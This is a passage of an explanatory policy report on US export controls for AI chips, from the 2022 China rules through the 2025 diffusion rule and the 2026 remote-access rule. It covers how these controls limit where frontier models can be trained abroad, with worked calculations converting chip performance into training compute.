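# US chip export controls, the AI diffusion rule and the limits they set on frontier training abroad

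## How a rule about chips can limit where models are trained

US export controls on AI chips restrict which companies, in which countries, may obtain the advanced chips used to train large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS issued the first broad set, aimed at China, in October 2022. In January 2025 it published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the diffusion rule, which extended the licence requirement worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 it repealed most of the rule and added a control on remote access, the use of chips over a network without possessing them.

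US chip export controls mostly regulate goods. A law that regulated training directly might instead require a developer to register or stop a large training run. But frontier training, meaning the training of models at or near the highest capability yet reached, takes so many controlled chips that a government with power over their sale also has some power over where the training happens. That power matters most for offshore training, meaning training in a country other than the one whose government wants to supervise or restrict it.

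### Why frontier training needs a large cluster, and why it can move

Training a model means adjusting billions of numerical weights, a little at a time, until the model predicts its training data well. Each adjustment takes a lot of arithmetic. A single Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip that went on sale in 2022, would need about 8,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations at realistic efficiency. Developers therefore divide the work among thousands or tens of thousands of chips and finish in months.

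In the usual training method, each chip processes its own share of the data, and then all the chips combine their results before the next step begins. Slow connections leave expensive hardware idle, so developers put the chips in one building or campus, or join several sites with very fast links. Under BIS's November 2026 rule, facilities count together if their operator has networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026).

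A cluster of this size is hard to hide and slow to build, and most of its value lies in chips from a handful of suppliers. But an engineer can start a training run on it from another continent over an ordinary network connection, and the finished model is a set of files that can be sent the same way.

If a country forbids training runs above a certain size, or permits them only under burdensome conditions, a developer could rent a cluster in a country with no such law. The first country might claim authority over its own companies wherever they operate, but it could do little to enforce the law against a foreign developer with no staff or assets within its borders. The restriction would then move training abroad without preventing it.

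The US controls grew out of a related but different worry, that companies in China would use foreign data centres to get computing power that the United States would not let them buy. When it announced the remote-access rule, BIS (2026) said that cloud computing had made it increasingly possible to use advanced American chips through data centres outside the restricted countries. In the rule itself, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS argues that computing power on this scale can train and run models that support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. (The rule uses "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the government's terminology.) Controls designed to limit who obtains a capability may work badly for a government worried that nobody can yet train a certain kind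 of model safely.

### Exports, reexports and transfers

The legal authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. BIS exercises it through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. An exporter must first determine whether the EAR cover an item and, if they do, then whether the particular transaction needs a licence. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns against confusing the two questions, since many items that are "subject to the EAR" can go to most buyers without a licence.

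The regulations cover everything located in the United States and goods of US origin wherever they are. They also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a set share of controlled US content, generally 10% or 25% of their value depending on the destination, and certain foreign-made goods whose production depends on US technology. According to BIS's *Guidance on reexports* (2015), a US-origin item remains under the regulations however many times it is resold.

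Three kinds of transaction can require permission:

- An **export** is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, under the definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*. Sending a controlled chip design to a factory in Taiwan by email counts, as does putting a server on a ship.
- A **reexport** is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another, as BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines it.
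- An **in-country transfer** is "a change in end use or end user" within one foreign country, in the words of BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*.

The EAR can still apply to chips after delivery, because its definition of a transfer doesn't require them to move. If a data centre in Kuala Lumpur buys servers for one purpose and later uses them for another, it may have made a transfer. Renting out computing time fits less easily into the definitions of export and reexport, because the chip stays where it is and the customer never receives it.

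Whether a covered transaction needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the end user and the end use. Items on the control list are identified by an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers containing them under 4A090. In October 2023, BIS simplified the chip category in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023) and divided it into paragraphs .a and .b, with the more powerful data-centre chips in .a.

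When the regulations require a licence, a seller may still avoid applying by using a licence exception, a standing permission for transactions that meet listed conditions. Otherwise the seller applies, and the outcome depends heavily on BIS's review policy for that kind of case. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless the applicant can show why the case is exceptional. Case-by-case review starts with neither presumption. A licence requirement can therefore be anything from a formality to nearly a ban, depending on the review policy.

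BIS can also change how it reviews licence applications while still requiring a licence. It did so in January 2026 for the Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, and for chips of similar or lower performance. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) still required a licence for every export of these chips from the United States to users in China, but it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review if the exporter met a list of conditions.

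### Where a company is, and where it is from

How these rules treat China depends partly on Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, which for export-control purposes includes Hong Kong. Macau is not on the list, so the chip rules name it separately.

Under the headquarters test, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, even when the buyer's data centre is in a country where they would not otherwise need one. A Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese when it buys chips for a site in Malaysia. The requirement dates from November 17, 2023, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it still applied despite the decision not to enforce the diffusion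 rule. Exporters had asked because the diffusion rule had moved the requirement to a different part of the regulations.

Under the test, a company can face stricter rules abroad than at home. In the January 2026 policy, BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered buyers outside China, so a Chinese company could have a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

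The test depends on where the buyer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so it does not cover a company that has Chinese investors but a genuine head office in Singapore and no Chinese parent. Because it applies to buyers, it also does not settle what happens when a Chinese company rents chips instead of buying them.

### A chip from California, by way of Taiwan, to Malaysia

Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, and many reach their buyers without entering the United States. US law covers them through the foreign direct product rule, which brings goods made abroad under the EAR because they were made with US technology, software or equipment. The rule has several versions for different goods, and the one for AI chips is paragraph (h) of BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

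A company in California might design a chip, have a contract manufacturer in Taiwan produce it, and sell it to a data-centre operator in Malaysia. Paragraph (h) first requires that the chip be of a controlled type, such as one in ECCN 3A090. It also requires one of two technological connections. The chip must either be the direct product of listed technology or software that is subject to the EAR, such as controlled chip-design technology, or come from a plant in which a "major component" is the direct product of listed US technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so one essential American-derived machine on the production line is enough. The Californian chip very probably has both connections.

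Paragraph (h) also has a destination condition, which now covers more places. In November 2024, it applied when the seller knew that the chip was going to a country in certain restricted groups, or to a company anywhere in the world that was headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A sale to a Malaysian-owned operator in Malaysia met neither condition. The diffusion rule replaced the list of destinations with "any location worldwide" (BIS, 2025), and Morrison Foerster point out that BIS kept this wording when it repealed most of the rest of the rule in November 2026. The shipment from Taiwan to Malaysia is now a reexport of an item subject to the EAR.

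The Malaysian operator's supplier needs a licence because in November 2026 BIS named Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil as countries where it saw a higher than normal risk of diversion. Diversion is the movement of controlled chips to a buyer, place or use that the licence or rule did not allow. If the operator belonged to a US-headquartered company, the supplier would not need a licence, as long as it met certain reporting requirements. If the operator belonged to a Chinese company, the headquarters test would apply and BIS would presumptively deny the licence. If the operator obtained its chips lawfully and then resold them to a firm in China, the sale would be another reexport, with its own licence requirement.

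The rule would not cover a chip designed and manufactured without any of the listed US technology, software or equipment, whatever its performance. The United States also cannot use its own police to enforce the rule in a country such as Malaysia. BIS can instead impose civil penalties on a foreign company that breaks the rules and deny it further US exports, as it reminds foreign buyers in its guidance on reexports. Losing access to supply is a serious threat to a data-centre business that will need the next generation of chips, but less of a threat to a buyer that wants one cluster and expects no more American chips.

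### From a chip's speed to the size of a training run

Rules about chips need a measure of how powerful a chip is. The EAR use total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation**

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses to store each number. An H100 performs at most about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The regulation's formula counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one step and then doubles the result, which gives the same TPP. Multiplying by bit length stops a manufacturer from making a chip look weaker or stronger by quoting its speed at another precision. The H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, for example, so its TPP there is nearly the same. If the TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value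 counts.

A cluster's computing power is the sum of its chips' TPP. For example, one notification procedure under the diffusion rule had applicants report a planned cluster's computing power when complete as the "aggregate TPP of all chips used in the cluster". Ten thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 158 million.

TPP is a speed, while the usual measure of a training run is the total number of operations it takes. To get from one to the other:

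**Training operations = (cluster TPP ÷ 16) × 10¹² × utilisation × seconds**

Dividing by 16 gives the peak speed at 16 bits in trillions of operations per second, and multiplying by 10¹² converts this to operations per second. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the cluster achieves in practice. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and some fail. All conversions from here on assume 40% utilisation and a 90-day run (7,776,000 seconds). For the 10,000 H100s, this gives 158 million ÷ 16 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 7,776,000, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

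| H100s | Aggregate TPP | Training operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,800 | 3.1 × 10²¹ |
| 1,000 | 15.8 million | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 10,000 | 158 million | 3.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 32,500 | 514 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 | 1.58 billion | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

These estimates depend on their assumptions. At 30% utilisation the 10,000 chips would perform 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 50% they would perform 3.8 × 10²⁵. A developer who trains with 8-bit numbers can get up to twice as many operations from the same hardware. TPP also leaves out memory speed, which can limit a chip's performance even when it has plenty of arithmetic power. BIS therefore set two limits in its January 2026 policy, a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

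Training time matters more to policy than any of these. Half as many chips running for twice as long perform the same number of operations, so about 16,000 H100s could also reach 10²⁶ operations in roughly six months. A ceiling on a cluster's TPP therefore limits how fast a developer can train a model of a given size, but it limits the size itself only to the extent that developers are unwilling to wait while their competitors move ahead. A developer with better methods can also train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

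### Location, owner, user and purpose

A rule about AI chips can depend on where a chip is, who owns it, who uses it, or what they use it for. Most of the US rules combine more than one of these, but it helps to consider them separately because each requires the government to know something different.

Location is the simplest basis for a rule. The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia applies because of where the chips are going, and officials can check compliance against shipping records or by visiting the building. Ownership is harder to check because someone has to trace the buyer's corporate parents. The headquarters test and the exemption for US-headquartered companies in Malaysia both depend on ownership. Both kinds of rule control hardware, so BIS can enforce them without knowing what the chips compute. They leave a lawful owner largely free to decide what to train.

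A chip rule can also limit what the chips are used for, but this is much harder to verify from outside the data centre, where a cluster training a frontier model looks much like one answering questions from millions of users. In the diffusion rule, a licence exception for companies from a group of close US partners required buyers to agree not to use the chips, without authorisation, to provide cloud services for training certain advanced models on behalf of companies from outside that group. Although this condition was attached to chips, it was a control on training, and BIS would have had to know what a cloud customer was training and how large the run was to tell whether the buyer had complied.

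Controls on use by a named class of customer fall in between. The core of the November 2026 rule is a control of this type, requiring a licence to supply chips to a data centre in any country when the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. The concept of an in-country transfer extends this requirement to data centres that take on such customers after the chips have arrived. The operator has to know who its customers are and how much computing power they receive. It generally does not have to know what they compute, though BIS made one exception based on purpose, for the commercial recommender systems that online shops and social media companies run.

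A Chinese customer above the threshold triggers the licence requirement whether it is training a frontier model or running a finished one. A French developer could train a much larger model in the same building without triggering this requirement.

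## The controls on China and the first licences for other countries, 2022 to 2024

BIS's first AI chip rule, in October 2022, restricted chips mostly by destination. It required a licence to send advanced chips to China, with a presumption of denial, but most Chinese companies could still buy the same chips for a data centre in Singapore. Over the next two years BIS extended the controls to Chinese-owned data centres abroad and to shipments to about 40 more countries, but it did not restrict renting computing power.

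### The October 2022 thresholds and the chips Nvidia redesigned

According to the text in the Federal Register, the October 2022 rule covered a chip only if its processing performance was at least 4,800, on the measure that BIS later named TPP, and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, only just met both conditions, with a TPP of 4,992 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second.

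Since a chip had to meet both conditions to be restricted, Nvidia needed to avoid only one of them. In November 2022 it introduced the A800 for the Chinese market, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 gigabytes per second. In March 2023 it followed with the H800, an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. Both chips could do training arithmetic as fast as the originals. Slower links make training less efficient, but engineers can recover much of the loss by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data, or exchange it while they are still calculating. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train its V3 model, which came out in December 2024 and rivalled leading American models on many tests.

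The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year. Their combined TPP is about 500 million, enough for roughly 10²⁶ operations in 90 days if one company had put them all in one cluster. BIS had expected the 2022 rule to bring in about 1,700 licence applications a year but received fewer. That may be because buyers could substitute the A800, which needed no licence, though the presumption of denial would also have discouraged them from applying.

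The 2022 rule also controlled sales for supercomputers in China, which could include sales of less powerful chips. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations per second) on 64-bit numbers, or 200 petaflops on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a room 65 feet square with a 10-foot ceiling. Between 1,500 and 3,000 H100s would reach the limit, depending on which of the chip's arithmetic units count. A seller needed a licence if it knew its goods would go into such a system, and no licence exception was available.

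For a company planning a frontier cluster in China, this was potentially a stricter limit than the chip thresholds. But whether it applied depended on what the seller knew, which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and on how tightly the operator packed the machines. BIS was unsure how far the definition extended, and in October 2023 it asked the public whether ordinary commercial data centres might increasingly fall under it.

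The 2022 rule also brought more foreign-made goods under US control when any of 28 named Chinese organisations was a party to the sale, even outside China. These organisations included national supercomputing centres, the server maker Sugon and the AI companies SenseTime and iFlytek, all of them already on the Entity List, BIS's list of organisations that need special licences. A further rule in the Federal Register extended the October controls to Macau in January 2023.

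### October 2023: chip density, Chinese owners and about 40 more countries

BIS announced its revision on October 17, 2023, and most of it took effect a month later, according to the law firm Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). BIS dropped the condition on link speed, so any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needed a licence. This ended unlicensed sales of the A800 and H800 to China.

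A manufacturer could have stayed below the main TPP threshold by selling smaller chips in larger numbers, so BIS added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and an area of 814 square millimetres, for a density of about 19. If Nvidia cut the design into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 3,950, below the main threshold, but the density would still be about 19. The rule put any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92 in the most restricted group, so the four smaller chips would also need a licence.

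BIS placed somewhat weaker chips in a second group. Exporters could send these to China without a licence if they notified BIS beforehand and it raised no objection within 25 days. A data-centre chip that was not dense enough for the stricter group fell into this one if its TPP was between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, which fell just outside both definitions.

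| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | Controlled for China in 2022 | Controlled for China in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,800 | 900 | 19 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,370 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic power, so a Chinese developer would need nearly seven times as many for the same training run. But it has more memory than the H100 and faster access to it, so it is much better suited to running finished models than its TPP suggests. The 2023 rule therefore made it considerably more expensive to build large training clusters in China with legally exported chips, but left Chinese companies a good supply of hardware for serving users.

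The same rule introduced the headquarters test. BIS had learned from public reporting that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries and using them in data centres outside China. It said it was concerned that these companies could set up cloud servers abroad and continue to train their AI models there. The test applied even in close partner countries such as Germany and Japan.

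BIS also extended the licence requirement to about 40 more countries. It chose them from existing EAR groups for countries of national security or missile proliferation concern, leaving out the close partners in those groups. The added countries included Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. BIS said it wanted to obstruct diversion through third countries, particularly those with commercial and research ties to China in AI.

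BIS applied a presumption of approval for most of these countries and expected the revised requirements to add only about 200 licence applications a year. But a company that wanted to build a large cluster in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi now needed the US government's permission, which officials could delay or attach conditions to.

### Delayed licences in the Gulf, and Microsoft's agreement with G42

The controls had begun to affect the Gulf states before the new rule. In August 2023, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required licences to export A100s and H100s to some customers outside China, including in parts of the Middle East. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that US officials had slowed the approval of large shipments to the region while they reviewed the security risks, so a presumption of approval evidently did not guarantee a quick decision. The countries affected included Saudi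 Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, which all wanted to import large numbers of the chips.

The most important test case was G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. US officials worried about its past dealings with Chinese suppliers, including Huawei. G42 said in late 2023 that it was phasing out Chinese hardware, and its investment fund sold its stakes in Chinese companies soon afterwards. In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, which would run its applications on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board.

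The two companies backed the deal with a binding security agreement, which they had developed with the US and Emirati governments and which included rules for checking customers' identities. Microsoft still needed US export licences to bring in the most advanced chips. Axios reported in December 2024 that the US government had granted a licence for a facility that Microsoft would operate in the Emirates. The licence required Microsoft to keep out anyone who worked for an organisation headquartered in China, was on the Entity List or came from a country under a US arms embargo.

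Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the Emirates under licences from the Biden administration. If Microsoft based that figure on peak speed, the chips have a combined TPP of about 107 million and, as a single cluster, could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. That is close to outside estimates of the computing used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. By the time of the December 2024 licence, US developers were building clusters several times as large.

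This case is good evidence that the controls affected the timing and ownership of large clusters in the Gulf. The evidence that they affected the clusters' size is weaker, because nobody can observe how many chips G42 would have bought without a licence requirement. Under the agreement, the US government got an American operator, restrictions on who could use the facility and a partner that had cut its ties to Chinese suppliers in return for a licence. None of the publicly reported conditions limited the size of the models that Microsoft or G42 could train.

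### October 2024: approved data centres

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which took effect on October 2, then let data-centre companies apply for approval as validated end users (VEUs). An approved company could receive advanced chips without an individual licence for each shipment. The programme covered countries where the chips needed a licence, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE, but excluded those in Country Group D:5, such as China.

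Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* describes a review of applications by the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State. They could ask for a list of the applicant's current and potential customers, its plans for physical and network security, and details of its dealings with organisations under US sanctions or restrictions. The applicant had to accept inspections by US officials, and its government had to give assurances about the safe use of the technology. The operator could transfer the chips within the country only to another of its own approved sites.

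Some of the conditions covered how the chips were used. Operators had to report twice a year on the use of their computing power, listing their customers and describing what each one used it for. BIS could also forbid an operator to provide computing power above a set threshold to organisations or countries of concern. A frontier training run in an approved data centre might therefore have appeared in a report to BIS, though perhaps months after it started. Operators did not generally need permission under the programme for such a run.

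The programme had little time to influence where companies built. BIS reworked it in the diffusion rule of January 2025, three and a half months after it began, when most of the large campuses planned for the Gulf were still at an early stage.

### Memory and chip factories

In the last weeks of the Biden administration, BIS issued two rules aimed mainly at AI chips designed in China. A Chinese company that could not buy H100s might still build a large cluster from domestic processors, if it could get the parts and manufacturing capacity.

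The December 2024 rule dealt with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to an AI processor and supply it with data. Only three companies, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States, made it in large volumes. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) argued that domestic production gave China another route to the advanced computing systems that the 2022 rule had tried to keep from it. The memory controls covered memory that could move more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which included every generation of high-bandwidth memory then in production. Companies had to comply with them from December 31, 2024.

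This rule mattered for clusters inside China, because a shortage of memory limits how many processors a Chinese manufacturer can finish. It had almost no effect on data centres elsewhere that used American chips, because memory already built into a processor counts as part of the processor, and other rules cover processors.

The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 covered factories that make chips to other companies' designs. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei AI processor and found silicon made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips. US rules had barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei since 2020, so another company had presumably placed the order.

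BIS had already tried to help foundries recognise such orders. In 2023 it added a warning sign to its compliance guidance. A foundry should suspect that a chip needed a licence if the chip contained more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, and the customer was Chinese or in one of the restricted countries. The warning applied only if the foundry knew those facts, and a customer could order the processor alone and have another company add the memory later.

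The 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof by having BIS presume that any logic chip made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or below was a controlled data-centre chip. A foundry could overcome the presumption if the designer was on an approved or authorised list, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. That limit rose in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The rule made it harder for Chinese designers to obtain processors through intermediaries, but developers with access to a foreign data centre did not need Chinese processors.

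### Growth in Malaysia

Malaysia was not among the countries BIS added to the licence requirement in October 2023, so most operators there could import H100s without a licence until the diffusion rule. The country's data-centre industry grew quickly in these years, especially in Johor, the state across the strait from Singapore. The market-research firm DC Byte put Johor's capacity at about 10 megawatts in 2021 and more than 1,300 megawatts in 2024, although the 2024 figure includes sites that were planned or under construction. In December 2023, Nvidia and the Malaysian company YTL announced AI data centres in Johor worth $4.3 billion. In May 2024, Microsoft promised to invest $2.2 billion in Malaysia. In June, Malaysia's trade minister said that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to spend about $2.1 billion on an AI centre in the country.

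Export controls explain only part of this growth. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed cautiously in 2022, while Johor, a short distance away, offered cheaper land and power. Megawatts are a poor measure of training capacity, because many data centres mainly store files and run websites. A site full of H100s would need roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, so 100 megawatts could support about 70,000 chips. The published totals do not show how many sites were filled with such chips.

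Johor and the Gulf both had money, available power and customers who wanted AI chips, but only Gulf operators had to wait for licences. Operators in Johor could also buy chips without accepting conditions about their customers, which may have mattered more to Chinese developers than avoiding the wait.

### Renting abroad

BIS had decided long before the AI controls that renting out computing power was not an export. In October 2008, a company asked whether the EAR applied to cloud computing if the provider sent the customer no controlled software or technology. BIS (2009) answered that it did not, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Providers therefore did not have to ask about their customers' nationality.

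Under the opinion, if a foreign user exported data that it had produced on rented machines, the provider would also not normally count as the exporter, because the user received the main benefit. For AI, this meant that a cloud company did not need an export licence merely because a foreign customer trained a model on its servers and took the weights away.

BIS confirmed its reasoning five years later in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which dealt with foreign customers who used software on an American server without downloading it. The customers sent data to the server and received processed data back, so the software never left the country. BIS therefore had no basis for requiring a licence, even if the customer was a foreign government and the software was a restricted encryption product.

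Under the 2009 opinion, a US provider still needed a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons programmes. BIS also said that if the licence for a particular computer restricted who could use it, that restriction might continue to apply even though the service itself needed no licence. It made an exception for systems that drew on a changing pool of machines, because nobody could tell which machine a customer was using.

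A licence for hardware could therefore restrict rentals, and the US government used that power in the Emirates, where Microsoft accepted limits on access to an entire facility. In Malaysia most operators needed no licence, so BIS could not impose such a condition on them. The headquarters test did not prevent rentals either, because it applied to the company that acquired the chips. A Chinese developer that could not lawfully buy 10,000 H100s for its own data centre in Johor could rent the same number from a Malaysian owner there, or rent them in the United States.

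Reuters reported in August 2024 that a review of more than 50 public tender documents had found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking access to restricted American technology through cloud services. Shenzhen University had spent about $28,000 on an Amazon cloud account, obtained through an intermediary, to use A100s and H100s. The tenders show that Chinese users knew about this gap in the controls and used it, but tenders from universities and other public bodies reveal little about frontier training, and private companies publish no comparable records. The gap remained open until the remote-access rule of November 2026, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

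BIS had recognised the problem in October 2023, when it revised the chip thresholds and asked cloud companies how they could tell whether a customer was developing a powerful AI model, and what further rules might be needed. It also asked whether manufacturers could build chips that were physically unsuitable for frontier training. One idea was to let up to 256 AI chips communicate quickly with each other but restrict traffic beyond the group to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each chip would use a tamper-resistant cryptographic key to identify the others in its group. A customer could then train small and medium-sized models, but a large cluster made of many groups would be impractically slow. BIS suggested that it could exempt such chips from the controls.

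### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

The Commerce Department tried to regulate chip rentals under a different law. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), published on January 29, relied on presidential emergency powers, mainly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, so the department did not have to argue that renting out a chip was an export.

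The proposal would carry out two executive orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 directed the department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. He was concerned that foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving on before investigators could trace them. President Biden's October 2023 order on AI added a requirement that the companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal would also make US providers ensure that foreign resellers of their services checked customers.

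The reporting duty would have applied when a transaction with a foreign customer "results or could result in the training" of a large AI model, a phrase quoted in Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposed Rule Impacting AI*. A provider would have had to report before the training run finished. JD Supra's *BIS Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* describes an example from the proposal in which a foreign corporation signs an agreement to train a large model on a US provider's infrastructure. The provider would have had to report the agreement if the planned model met the technical conditions.

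Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* notes that the proposal left those conditions to the Secretary of Commerce. Biden's order provisionally covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in a single data centre capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A developer could have reached 10²⁶ operations in 90 days with a third as many chips and stayed outside the definition, so the final rule would have needed a lower threshold for cluster size to catch most runs of that scale.

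This would have let the department supervise training much more directly than a chip control. It applied to customers from every foreign country, so a US provider would have had to report a French developer as well as a Chinese one. But it was chiefly a reporting rule. The department could prohibit or restrict accounts only through separate "special measures" against foreign persons or jurisdictions linked to malicious cyber activity, and it planned to investigate before using them.

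The proposal's main weakness was that it covered only US providers and the companies that resold their services, so it did not apply to a Malaysian company renting out its own chips. When the department first asked for views on customer identification in 2021, some companies had warned that foreign customers might move to cloud providers based outside the United States. Others had doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers from getting access. The first objection is more serious for frontier training, because a developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars has good reason to compare countries. The proposal would have given a Chinese developer another reason to choose data centres in Johor over those in Virginia.

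The department took comments until April 29, 2024, but had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. The revocation removed the basis for the reporting duty, but the 2021 order on customer identification remained in force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

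## The January 2025 diffusion rule: country tiers, ceilings and company quotas

BIS published the diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025), on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The agency's earlier controls covered places where it thought even a few advanced chips could help a hostile military or intelligence service. The new rule added limits on large quantities of chips going almost anywhere else, because BIS wanted to influence where companies built clusters big enough to train the most advanced models.

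Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. Any estimate of what the ceilings and quotas would have done is therefore based on the rule's text and companies' plans at the time.

### One licence requirement, three groups of countries

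The rule required a licence to send the more powerful group of data-centre chips (ECCN 3A090.a), or computers containing them, to any country. BIS relaxed this requirement through licence exceptions and review policies that varied with the buyer's country. Commentators called the resulting groups of countries Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3.

Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 partners: Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it had chosen places whose governments had taken measures against diversion and whose companies were likely to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. NATO membership was not enough to qualify, and Poland, the three Baltic states, Greece and Portugal were left out. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*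 (2025), Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, suggests that the United States also wanted partners with export controls and enforcement much like its own.

Tier 3 was Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, which include China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Venezuela and more than a dozen others listed in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS kept the presumption of denial for exports of any quantity to these countries and to companies headquartered in them.

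Tier 2 covered all other countries, more than 120 according to PYMNTS's *Data Centers, AI Rules, Chip Limits and OpenAI Talks Policy*. Israel, Switzerland, Singapore and India were in the same tier as Yemen.

A buyer in Tier 1 could receive unlimited chips without a licence, but only if its ultimate parent was also headquartered in Tier 1. An Emirati company that wanted H100s for a data centre in Germany therefore had to apply for a licence. An eligible buyer signed a certificate once, promising among other things not to pass the chips on to companies from outside Tier 1. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving chips with a combined TPP of 253 million, or about 16,000 H100s.

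Some hardware remained outside this system. The slightly weaker chips in ECCN 3A090.b still needed a licence only for the countries BIS had listed in 2023. Sellers could also ship powerful chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, to Tier 2 without a licence. *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), by the research firm Rhodium Group, points out that Nvidia's H20 did not count against the ceilings either, so a Tier 2 buyer could have bought any number of H20s.

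### The ceiling for a Tier 2 country

BIS allocated each Tier 2 country a total of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for 2025 to 2027. India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same allocation as Iceland, with about 400,000.

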